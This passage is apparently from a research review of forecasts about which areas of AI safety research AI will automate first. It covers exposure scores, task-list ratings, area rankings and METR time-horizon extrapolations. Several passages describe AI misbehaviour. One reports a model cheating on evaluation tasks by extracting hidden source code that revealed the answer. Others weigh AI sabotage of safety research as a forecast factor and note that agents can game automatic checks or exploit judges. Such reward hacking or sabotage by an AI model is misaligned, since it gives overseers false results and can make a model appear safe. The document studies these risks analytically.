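In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Acemoglu, Autor and co-authors studied US job adverts from 2010 to 2018. Firms with more exposure to AI advertised more AI jobs and fewer jobs of other kinds. Epoch AI notes that this held for the ability-based index, the patent-based index and, less robustly, the suitability ratings. These three measures barely correlate with each other, so the result doesn't show which one a forecaster should use.

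Since 2022 the main dispute has been about timing. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used monthly US unemployment insurance records from 2015 to 2025 to estimate how likely people in each occupation were to claim benefits. Workers in highly exposed occupations, such as programmers, are normally less likely to claim than construction workers. This gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release that November. After the release, the likelihood of claiming levelled off in the most exposed occupations.

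The change tracked US interest rates, which started to rise in March 2022. Once Frank and colleagues adjusted for interest rates, exposure explained almost nothing more about the period after ChatGPT's release. Without that adjustment, they would have found a large effect. In more than ten million LinkedIn profiles, they found that people who graduated from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and that this gap also opened before ChatGPT's release. Other possible causes include the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology and a tax change that made software developers more expensive to employ.

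The strongest evidence that exposure scores predict job changes comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), the pattern remains after controlling for interest rates and remote work, and when the technology industry is excluded. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022.

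One supporting study, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, doesn't rely on exposure scores alone. It compares junior employment at firms that advertise generative-AI roles with junior employment at firms that don't, and finds a relative decline at the AI adopters from 2023. Frank and colleagues call this the closest existing design to what is needed, but point out that junior employment had already begun to flatten in mid-2022.

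These findings conflict less than they seem to. Unemployment insurance data miss many recent graduates, who may not qualify to claim, so Frank and colleagues' main data could overlook the group that Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry about. However, the payroll gap opened gradually, with no jump when ChatGPT appeared, and it shrinks when the analysis controls for education. Yet it was still widening in 2026, which the interest-rate rises of 2022 don't obviously explain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not causal estimates. On present evidence, AI probably did not start the decline in exposed jobs, but it may well be adding to it for people early in their careers.

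British data show that even the direction of such results can depend on the choice of rater. With each of the nine models' ratings, Henseke and colleagues found that new job adverts fell in exposed occupations, relative to others, after 2022. But people can do most highly exposed jobs from home, and remote work was also changing during these years. After the researchers adjusted for remote work, seven models' ratings showed a significant relative increase in adverts and the other two showed a small decrease. Pay in exposed occupations fell relative to other pay under all nine sets of ratings, by around 2% for a typical difference in exposure, but that decline had begun before ChatGPT.

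The employment evidence does little to support or undermine the use of exposure scores to rank research tasks. Employers may hire fewer juniors before AI has automated any work, because they expect it to do so later. Alignment teams have more projects than people, so they could keep hiring even after automating many of their tasks.

### From the whole economy to safety research

Exposure scores have not been tested in safety research itself, so any conclusion about their accuracy there is inferred from other work. The main obstacle to this inference is restriction of range. A score can predict well across a wide variety of cases but badly within a narrow group that lacks the differences it detects best. Across the economy, exposure scores succeed largely by separating computer-based work from physical and face-to-face work. But safety research is nearly all computer-based, and its areas share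 much of their daily work.

Most safety tasks would therefore fall into E1 or E2, where the 2023 benchmark had an AUC of 0.543. If that figure carried over, the benchmark would rank a used task above an unused one in about 54 of every 100 pairs. The figure could well be lower for safety tasks, because they resemble each other much more closely than the feasible tasks in Mouchel and colleagues' test, which came from hundreds of occupations.

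Some of the improvement in the newer ratings probably comes from distinctions that don't arise in safety research. Mouchel and colleagues list examples of tasks that the new models rated differently from GPT-4. Those that dropped to E0 include announcing flight delays, explaining blood collection to patients and presenting cases to juries, all of which must be done in person. Recognising such tasks would not help to rank interpretability against scalable oversight. Some of those that rose from E2 to E1 are more relevant, such as developing economic models and analysing website data. The newer ratings may therefore keep part of their advantage in research, but nobody knows how much.

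Small differences between tasks can determine whether AI helps or hurts. In an experiment described by Epoch AI, Dell'Acqua and co-authors gave management consultants GPT-4 for two kinds of work. On developing new products, it made them 25% faster and raised the quality of their work by more than 40%. On a business problem that combined company data with interviews, it reduced the rate of correct answers by 19%. The researchers had chosen a problem that GPT-4 could not easily solve from the instructions alone. A rater who saw only a one-line description of each task could easily have put both in the same class. In safety research, summarising ten papers and noticing that all ten share a mistaken assumption might also look similar on a task list.

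The range could be wider than assumed in this argument. Raters might put coding in E1 and tasks that call for human judgement, such as signing off a safety assessment, in E0. The scores would then separate work that AI may take over early from work that may stay with people for longer, which is the distinction that matters most for planning. But the Claude data can't be used to check such E0 ratings, because they include no use for any task that GPT-4 rated E0. For the same reason, Mouchel and colleagues could not use them to check any of the 170 pairs that their index moved out of E0.

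Recorded AI use may also be the wrong outcome for testing exposure scores. If safety researchers already use AI for nearly every task, whether they use it can't separate one task from another. A better test would track how much time people still spend on each task, which conversation counts don't measure.

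## Exposure ratings applied to AI research and to safety research

No published study seems to list safety research tasks, rate their exposure, and estimate each task's share of the work in its area. Epoch AI's June 2026 list has tasks and ratings, but it covers AI research in general and doesn't divide it into areas. Two forecasts, from January and May 2026, rank the areas of safety research, but they rate each area as a whole rather than task by task.

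### A task list for AI research

Epoch AI reviewed the literature and brainstormed to make a finer list than O\*NET's, with more than sixty tasks that researchers do at leading AI companies. The tasks fall into six categories that follow a project from start to finish. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists them as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each category has subcategories, and the three under Run are watching training and evaluation runs in progress, keeping large computing clusters working, and keeping the service that delivers models to users reliable.

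The researchers split a task whenever they thought AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They split work that calls for research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, into finer tasks because people disagree about it. These choices make the list better suited than O\*NET to forecasting the order of automation. They also build a rough forecast into the list, since someone with other expectations would have divided the tasks differently.

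Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it:

- 0, not used: AI adds nothing.
- 1, marginal: AI is handy now and then, for looking something up or polishing text.
- 2, assists: AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, but a person does most of the work and checks all of it.
- 3, collaborates: AI does large pieces under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together.
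- 4, leads: AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves.
- 5, autonomous: AI does the task with little or no human involvement.

An exposure score estimates what AI could speed up, whereas these ratings describe what AI already does and how much people still do. A task that researchers could hand to AI but prefer to do themselves is exposed but still gets a low rating. The ratings are therefore closer to the outcome that exposure scores are supposed to predict. If someone re-rated the list every six months, the dates on which tasks reached 4 or 5 would show the order in which they were automated, and forecasters could check today's exposure scores against that order.

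Averaging the ratings would lose much of this. If one area has every task rated 3, and another has half its work rated 1 and half rated 5, both average 3, but AI has completely taken over some of the work only in the second area.

AI companies have begun to use the scale. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI led 26% of Anthropic's AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, so at least 64% was at exactly level 3. Because the six-point scale gives nearly two thirds of the work the same rating, it can't rank that work. The same restriction of range weakens exposure scores among computer-based tasks.

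Anthropic published only totals, so its figures can't show whether evaluations are more automated than interpretability. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a total can also hide a line of research in which AI already leads every task. They want companies to report levels for each category of task and to flag such lines of research. A series of such reports would be better evidence of the order of automation than any new exposure score.

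OpenAI has sorted the activity of its coding agents into the same six categories, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Use of the agents grew across the stages of research between January and August 2026, but they seldom did high-level planning. This fits the common view that AI will take over decisions last, though the records can't show why planning was rare. The agents may plan badly, researchers may prefer to plan for themselves, or planning may take few requests.

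Epoch AI's researchers call their ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt. It appeared in a newsletter for informal opinions, which Epoch AI says are the writers' own. The researchers also point out that AI systems may not do research the way people do. A human researcher writes a memo to summarise the main findings, but if AI systems share results in other ways, memo writing might never need to be automated. If future AI makes progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, a list based on human work would leave out the important tasks.

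### How much safety work the list covers

Much of a safety researcher's week would fit the list, since people in every experimental area write code, watch runs, analyse results and write them up. Pistillo and colleagues note that the list also includes research decisions about which experiment to run next, whether to commit a lot of computing power to a project, and what to add to the company's main model. The list leaves out safety-critical decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents.

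That omission matters because a company needs an overall safety assessment to make such decisions. The list probably works best for the crisp work that safety and capabilities researchers share, and worst for the hard-to-supervise work that sets safety research apart. A forecaster who scored safety research with the list as it stands would overestimate its exposure to automation.

Adding the missing tasks would be fairly easy, but dividing the list among the areas of safety research would be harder. Epoch AI decided against arranging the tasks by stage of model development, partly because writing experiment code would appear under every stage. It would also appear under every area of safety research. If it had the same rating in each area, the areas could differ only in how much time researchers spend on it. But AI may be much better at writing code that attacks a model through its chat interface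 than at writing code that traces a signal inside it, and a single rating would hide that difference.

### The criteria behind the January forecast

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates whole areas instead of tasks. Its author spent about a week on it and drew on three earlier pieces of work.

Carlsmith divides research into work that improves a number, experimental science and conceptual work. His typical examples of conceptual fields are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, which have a much weaker record of agreement and clear progress than experimental science. In the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he called it very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate. A reader objected there that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual progress. If so, even experimental areas contain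 steps that people can check only by thinking.

Hobbhahn's criteria were task structure, clear objectives and feedback. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, he separates pipeline automation, in which AI carries out a procedure that people designed, from research automation, in which AI also supplies the ideas. In 2025 he thought AI could already run many safety pipelines, but he was much more sceptical about research automation.

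His distinction separates tasks within each area. For evaluations, he expects AI to first build complex test environments, then keep improving them with little direction, and finally work out which threats to test for. He thinks red teaming is easier than AI research in general because it is narrower and has a clear objective. Monitoring, a large part of AI control, could benefit early because researchers can make progress without a major insight, by trying many small variations such as a new prompt for the monitor or a different mix of training data.

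Interpretability tasks vary more in how soon they could be automated. Once researchers have settled the conceptual question, much of the remaining work is repetitive, such as labelling thousands of a model's internal features according to the inputs that activate them. AI could also soon try small variations on an existing method. But Hobbhahn expects developing a completely new approach to be significantly harder to automate than the median capabilities project, because researchers have struggled for years to say how they would evaluate one. He also expects scalable oversight to be automated late, because he thinks it is held back mostly by a lack of concepts, so faster execution would help little.

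For the remaining source, *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers, who considered engineering more automatable than coming up with ideas. The January forecast has nearly the same order as Hobbhahn's criteria, but this is weak confirmation because the forecaster had read those criteria first.

### Seven factors and ten areas

The forecast covers five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research. The capabilities areas are pre-training (the first and largest stage of training a model), post-training (the later stages that shape its behaviour), data generation, agent scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), and the efficiency of training and running models. The author rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with 10 the most favourable to a speed-up:

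- Task length: shorter tasks score higher. A task here is a piece of work that people can't usefully break down further.
- Engineering: routine and engineering work scores higher than work that needs insight.
- Data: areas with more papers and open code for AI to learn from score higher.
- Feedback: areas with clear criteria for success score higher. Clear criteria also make it possible to train AI directly on the work.
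- Labour: areas limited by labour score higher than areas limited by computing power, where extra researchers, human or AI, would help less.
- Scheming: areas score lower if an AI secretly working against its developers would have more reason to sabotage them.
- Incentive: areas in which AI companies have more reason to invest score higher.

The author skimmed papers from each area and read AI-written reports about its daily work. The author also counted papers on Google Scholar for the data factor, and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate ten papers per area for the engineering factor. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT then rated every area on every factor. The author's own judgement makes up 62.5% of each final number, and the models' combined rating makes up the other 37.5%.

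The table gives the results for the safety areas, with the mean of the five capabilities areas for comparison. Each score in the last row is the weighted average of the ratings above it.

| Factor | Weight | Evaluations | Control | Interpretability | Scalable oversight | Theory | Capabilities, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | 1.0 | 7.62 | 6.25 | 7.62 | 4.00 | 2.12 | 5.57 |
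| Engineering | 1.5 | 7.56 | 6.06 | 4.56 | 5.00 | 1.50 | 7.09 |
| Data | 0.2 | 4.12 | 2.00 | 4.88 | 2.25 | 3.00 | 6.80 |
| Feedback | 2.5 | 3.62 | 4.38 | 3.88 | 3.88 | 1.38 | 7.50 |
| Labour | 2.5 | 7.62 | 8.12 | 7.88 | 6.75 | 10.00 | 4.45 |
| Scheming | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.60 |
| Incentive | 0.5 | 5.38 | 4.62 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 1.88 | 9.13 |
| Score | | 5.93 | 5.78 | 5.53 | 4.76 | 4.04 | 6.45 |

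The safety areas average 5.21, so the author expects most capabilities areas to reach a tenfold speed-up before safety research does. The exception is pre-training, which scores 5.37 because progress there depends so much on computing power. Evaluations, which here means only tests for dangerous capabilities, score highest among the safety areas because their tasks are short and need a lot of engineering, even though their feedback is worse than that of any other safety area except theory.

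The forecast does not account for how easily people can divide work among many AI agents, where human approval would slow the work, or whether researchers would move to other areas. It also leaves out that some problems may get harder over time, for instance because adversaries get stronger. The author warns that the results are sensitive to the weights.

### What happens when the weights change

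The labour factor deserves the closest look because it has one of the two largest weights and is the only factor that substantially favours safety. Feedback alone puts capabilities research ahead by 1.18 points, and labour offsets 1.05 of those, leaving a lead of 0.13. Most of the published 1.24-point lead comes from the four smaller factors other than task length.

Labour also differs from the other factors because it concerns how much the work would help if AI did it. Most of the others concern whether AI can do the work or whether companies will use it to do so. Alignment theory gets the maximum 10 for labour because theorists need hardly any computing power, and this rating supplies about 72% of theory's total score. But AI labour can't speed up theory until AI can do the work, and the other ratings imply that it mostly can't.

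Multiplying by the labour factor instead of adding it is another way, besides leaving it out, to see how much the scores depend on it. The speed-up should be small if AI can do little of an area's work or if labour hardly limits progress there, and multiplication gives that result where addition doesn't. The last column below multiplies each area's score without the labour factor by its labour rating as a fraction of 10. The values in this column are lower overall, so they can be compared only with each other.

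| Area | Published score | Without labour | Multiplied by labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding | 7.35 | 7.65 | 5.06 |
| Efficiency | 7.09 | 7.84 | 4.12 |
| Data generation | 6.22 | 7.18 | 2.79 |
| Post-training | 6.21 | 6.96 | 3.05 |
| Evaluations | 5.93 | 5.23 | 3.99 |
| Control | 5.78 | 4.82 | 3.91 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | 4.57 | 3.60 |
| Pre-training | 5.37 | 6.70 | 1.42 |
| Scalable oversight | 4.76 | 3.94 | 2.66 |
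| Theory | 4.04 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Safety average | 5.21 | 4.03 | 3.15 |
| Capabilities average | 6.45 | 7.27 | 3.29 |

Without the labour factor, the safety average falls to about 4.0, the capabilities average rises to about 7.3, and every capabilities area scores above every safety area. Multiplying the factors brings the two averages close together and moves evaluations, control and interpretability ahead of post-training and data generation. The same ratings can therefore support either a confident forecast that capabilities research speeds up first or no clear forecast, depending on how they are combined. The data give no reason to prefer one method.

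The order within safety research is more stable. It is the same in all three columns: evaluations, control, interpretability, scalable oversight, theory. With equal weights for all seven factors, only control and interpretability change places. The top of the order is more sensitive to small changes in the ratings. Only 0.15 separates evaluations from control, and a one-point change in an area's feedback rating moves its score by 0.29, so rating evaluations one point lower on feedback would put control first. The forecast therefore supports a division into three areas that are easier to automate and two that are harder, but gives little support for any particular order among the easier three.

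### Objections to the ratings

In the discussion of a second version of the forecast, a commenter disputed the task-length ratings, which are about equal for safety and capabilities research. The objection concerns future AI systems that do well at tasks taking hours but fail at tasks taking months. Capabilities researchers want to know whether a new system is more capable, and the obvious test is to give it hard tasks. If the system handles most week-long tasks, that test takes a week or more, so researchers would have to speed it up or find a quicker substitute.

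On this view, many alignment experiments would stay short. The most natural test of whether an AI is aligned would be to let it gain enough power to take over and see whether it does. Nobody can run that test, so alignment researchers already rely on substitutes, many of which take minutes or hours. The commenter allowed for two exceptions on the capabilities side. Efficiency researchers hold a model's abilities constant, so they don't need to measure them, and pre-training researchers already have a good, quick measure in how well a model predicts text.

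The author was willing to defer on task length, but that factor has too little weight to change the result. Even if every safety area had a 10 for task length and every capabilities area had a 1, capabilities research would still lead by 5.92 to 5.73. The commenter later decided that the objection belonged under feedback, where it has more force. If the feedback ratings for post-training, data generation and agent scaffolding fell to the safety average, capabilities research's lead would halve, from 1.24 points to 0.62. So the objection weakens the forecast only if nobody finds good substitutes for long tests, and even then it does not overturn it.

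The same commenter thought the argument relied too much on scheming, since AI systems of roughly human ability may not scheme. The author replied that removing this factor would not change the conclusion. The published ratings support this, since capabilities research still scores higher without the factor, at 6.34 to 5.40.

Another commenter proposed an eighth factor, how much an area benefits from quantity over quality. Many mediocre ideas for pre-training are of little use, but control researchers can learn from thousands of examples in which an attacker plants a flaw in code, even if the attacks would fool only amateurs. The author agreed that this factor would favour control and data generation, and probably evaluations. It would therefore widen the gap between the easier safety areas and theory.

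A reader of *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* questioned its assumption that capabilities research needs less taste and creativity than safety research. The forecast's five capabilities areas all concern improvements to current language models, so they leave out discoveries like the transformer, the design behind those models. The author accepted that the forecast would become much less relevant if progress came from a different kind of AI. This affects the comparison between the two fields, because the forecast rates safety research partly on its hardest conceptual problems but leaves the equivalent problems out of capabilities research.

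The author also thinks that tasks would be a better unit than areas, and recommends asking researchers to describe a recent day or project, how long each part took, and how current AI could help. After one pilot interview, the author advised against abstract questions of the kind used for the January ratings, such as asking people to rate data availability from 1 to 10.

### A ranking in nearly the opposite order

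An informal ranking from May 2026, by someone moving into technical AI safety, uses only two factors, feedback quality and economic incentive, each rated out of 5. It covers more areas than the January forecast, including the governance of AI technology and the founding of new organisations. Five areas appear in both:

| Area | Feedback, May | Incentive, May | Place in May | Place in January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
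| Scalable oversight | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Control | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Evaluations | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Theory | 1 | 1 to 2 | 5 | 5 |

The May ranking reverses the order of the four areas other than theory. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the opposite order. The two rankings agree on the four pairs that include theory and disagree on the other six, so tau is (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2. Two random orderings of five areas would have a tau this low or lower about 41% of the time.

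The May order puts scalable oversight first, although interpretability has the highest total rating, 9 out of 10 compared with 8 for scalable oversight. The author had at first put interpretability on top, but moved scalable oversight above it because better oversight would make it possible to automate the other areas. The author admits that this may be circular, since researchers may need good oversight before they can safely automate research on oversight. Ranking the areas by their totals would raise tau to 0.

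The January forecast and the May ranking disagree partly because they predict different things. The January forecast predicts which areas will first progress ten times as fast as they do today, which doesn't require full automation. The May ranking predicts where AI will first run the whole research process with few or no people involved, and assumes an AI with superhuman coding and reasoning. Under that assumption, short tasks and a lot of engineering no longer give an area much advantage. Removing those two factors from the January model moves evaluations from first to third among the safety areas. Theory also overtakes scalable oversight, purely because of its score of 10 for labour.

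Both orders could therefore be right. AI might speed up evaluations early by writing the test environments, but evaluations might still need people for a long time because someone has to decide which threats to test for.

The January and May ratings also differ on the areas themselves. If we count only the January ratings for feedback and incentive, with their original weights, control still comes first, and evaluations, scalable oversight and interpretability are almost level. So the choice of factors explains why evaluations lose their lead, but not why interpretability does so well in May. Interpretability's feedback rating is 5 out of 5 in May, compared with 3.88 out of 10 in January. The May author was thinking of methods that researchers can check by changing a model's internal signals and observing its answers, and expected new methods to be harder to automate. Hobbhahn made much the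 same distinction, and anyone who gives interpretability a single rating has to favour one side of it.

The meaning of "evaluations" also varies. The May ranking includes tests of how a model tends to behave, which its author considers harder to validate than tests of what the model can do. The January forecast rates only the latter. A task list would make such differences visible, because two raters would at least have to rate the same work.

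One reader of the May ranking doubted that the order matters much, because the areas require the same core research skills. The author agreed that once AI has automated one area, the others will soon follow, but still expected the areas whose work is easier to check to be automated first.

Theory comes last in both rankings, and poor feedback is a main reason in each. That view of feedback may already be out of date for part of the field. Pistillo and colleagues describe how OpenAI ran around 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to produce a machine-verified solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Where a program can check a proof, feedback is as clear as on any benchmark. An alignment theorist who can state a question as a theorem could use the same kind of check, although no program can verify that the theorem captures what safety requires.

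Theory's score in the January model is very sensitive to its feedback rating. If theory had the same feedback rating as scalable oversight, the two areas would score almost the same. If its rating were 9.12, which the author gave to efficiency research, and nothing else changed, theory's score would rise from 4.04 to 6.29, above every other safety area. Theory's place at the bottom therefore depends heavily on how much of it researchers can turn into theorems worth proving.

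## Forecasts based on how long tasks take

Unlike exposure scores, the main rival method produces dates. It does this by tracking the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length means the time a skilled person needs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025. Its researchers time people on a set of mostly software tasks and have models attempt the same tasks. They then fit a curve to how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

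### From a horizon to a date

A forecaster needs the current horizon, the time it takes to double, and the horizon that the work requires:

date = now + doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. METR published its newest figures in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

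Suppose a research project takes one person 1,000 hours, or about six months. To get there from one working week of 40 hours, the horizon has to grow 25-fold, which is 4.64 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 16.7 months, so the forecast date is April 2028.

The same arithmetic gives the time gap between two areas of research, which an exposure score can't. If one area's tasks take ten times as long as another's, AI can do them 3.3 doublings later, or about a year at the current pace.

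The date also depends on the required success rate. METR (2026) calculates the horizon at any success rate *p* as *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls with task length. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.81 and a 99% horizon of only half a minute. If GPT-6 Astra's curve has the same shape, its 80% horizon is a little over seven hours, and requiring 80% success on the 1,000-hour project moves the date to January 2029. A 50% success rate may be enough for a researcher who can quickly spot failures, but even 80% would be far too low for a safety assessment that nobody can check reliably.

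### A forecast for interpretability

In 2025, a safety researcher used this method to forecast when AI would automate open-ended interpretability research, with AI running the whole research process and developing new approaches. The researcher estimated that this would require a time horizon of 40 to 1,000 hours and that AI time horizons would double every 100 to 250 days. The researcher gave a 66% chance that automation would arrive between 2027 and 2030.

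The argument relied on a way to score interpretability research automatically. One AI agent studies a model and develops a method for interpreting its internals. A second agent applies the method to tasks the first has never seen, such as predicting how widely a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) will work. The first agent is rewarded if its method makes the second more accurate, or lets it reach an answer with less computing power than it would need if it only observed the model's behaviour. The forecaster ruled out using another model as the judge, because the first agent would learn to exploit the judge's biases.

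The dates therefore apply only to research that people can score reliably. The forecaster saw no reason to assume the same schedule for questions such as whether a model seeks power, where much of the research is working out what to measure.

Measured progress since then has been close to the fast end of the assumed range. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. The horizon then grew from GPT-5's level to a working week by November 2026, which is about 4.1 doublings in 15 months, or one every 114 days. METR changed its tasks in between, so this is only a rough comparison.

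Even forecasters who followed the trend closely underestimated progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, her forecast already looked much too low, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

This table updates the interpretability forecast from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026. The middle row is the geometric mean of the required range.

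| Required horizon | Doubling every 100 days | Every 3.6 months | Every 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | Already reached | Already reached | Already reached |
| 200 hours | July 2027 | August 2027 | June 2028 |
| 1,000 hours | February 2028 | April 2028 | January 2030 |

The required horizon now matters more than the doubling time, but it has the least evidence behind it. The forecaster pointed out that the time researchers spend on a paper is hard to convert into a required horizon. If they could have worked on the paper's problems in parallel, perhaps only the longest chain of dependent steps should count. Cutting the requirement from 1,000 hours to 125 would bring the forecast date forward by almost 11 months.

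METR measures the horizon mainly on software tasks with automatic checks, and horizons in interpretability may be much shorter, so the first row doesn't mean that AI can already do open-ended interpretability research. The work agents actually do in interpretability is a better test.

### Errors in the measurements

Errors in the horizon have a limited effect on the forecast date because the formula takes the horizon's logarithm. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines what happens if METR's estimates of human working time are wrong. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which at the current pace moves a forecast date by a little over four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR timed stronger people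 on the harder tasks, the true doubling time could be different, but this possible bias remains untested.

The time horizons of individual models are harder to estimate. Cotra gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Those bounds are 3.6 doublings apart, or 13 months at the current pace. METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated how long they take people rather than measuring it. Its new suite has longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of its human completion times are also estimates.

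Some models also cheat on test tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. An agent could similarly game an automatic check in a safety experiment, and the false result might make a model appear safe.

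### The "rising tide" result

Task length can predict the order of automation only if longer tasks are much harder for AI. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found that longer tasks are only slightly harder for AI across much of the labour market.

Their project covers more than 20,000 examples of work built from O\*NET tasks, and the preliminary results use over 17,000 evaluations from more than 3,000 tasks. The researchers first had GPT-4 remove tasks where a language model would save less than 10% of the time. They then gave realistic examples of the remaining tasks to more than 40 models. People with experience in the job estimated how long each example would take and rated the answers from 1 to 9. An answer succeeded if it scored at least 7, which meant a manager would accept it without edits as minimally sufficient.

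On average, making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate from 60% to about 52%. In roughly three quarters of the job families, length had no statistically detectable effect. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a rising tide because AI improves at short and long tasks together. In a crashing wave, the success rate falls steeply with length, and each advance takes AI from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks within a narrow range of lengths.

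When success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, other differences between tasks easily outweigh length. Success averaged 47% in legal work and 73% in installation, maintenance and repair. At the average slope, a task would have to become about 4,000 times as long for success to fall by those 26 percentage points. Job family alone would therefore often predict the order of automation better than length alone.

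A flat curve also makes the horizon less informative. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the horizon doubles every 3.8 months, close to METR's figure, but the success rate on tasks of a given length rose by only 8 to 11 percentage points a year. Near 50%, a five-point error in the success rate would change the horizon by more than a factor of four.

Research on AI may not follow the labour-market pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its agents succeed on tasks that its own researchers delegate. According to The Rundown AI's summary, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October 2026 the agents completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight hours. If tasks in the second group are typically twice as long, success falls with length nearly as steeply as it does on METR's tests.

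The table compares the slopes. The log-odds of a success rate *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The last column shows what a 60% success rate becomes when tasks are ten times as long.

| Tasks | Fall in log-odds for a tenfold increase in length | 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests, GPT-5 | 1.9 | 19% |
| OpenAI's delegated research tasks | 1.5 | 25% |
| Labour-market tasks, all models | 0.31 | 52% |

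Some of the difference may come from measurement, since noise in workers' estimates of task length would flatten the curve and evaluators may miss errors more easily in long answers. Mertens and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the slope reflects how many steps of a task depend on earlier ones. Labelling thousands of a model's internal features could take a person months, but the labels are mostly independent, so AI might do this work early. A week-long experiment in which each result determines the next step could be harder to automate. Length may therefore be a good guide within experimental work but a poor one across all of safety research. The January 2026 forecast gave task length only a moderate weight.

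### Short tasks that AI still fails

Real work can defeat AI at lengths well below its measured horizon. In February 2026, when the longest horizons were around six hours, an Epoch AI writer gave agents three tasks from the organisation's own work and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get a usable result. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes what happened:

| Task | Result | Even chance of success by |
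|---|---|---|
| Recreate an interactive website for an economic model | The site worked, but many predictions were wrong and features were missing | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied survey data | After about forty comments over two rounds, it still had so many small errors that the writer preferred to start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | One agent struggled to copy the text; another copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

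The writer expected AI to manage the website before the copying task, even though the website would take a person several days and the copying task takes about two hours. Task length alone would predict the opposite order. METR's time horizons for tasks that involve using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures, which helps explain the order the writer expected. If horizons double about twice a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for such tasks, that gap amounts to a lag of roughly three years.

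The trial was small, the writer chose tasks that would be hard for AI, and someone more skilled with agents might have got further. However, a later test suggests that newer models still have the same problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real Epoch AI tasks, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees.

Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The true gap could be smaller because some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If the estimated gap is real and the internal horizons grow as fast as METR's, dates based on METR's figures are about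 a year and a half too early. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown more slowly, which would delay the dates further.

### Dates for work that nobody can score

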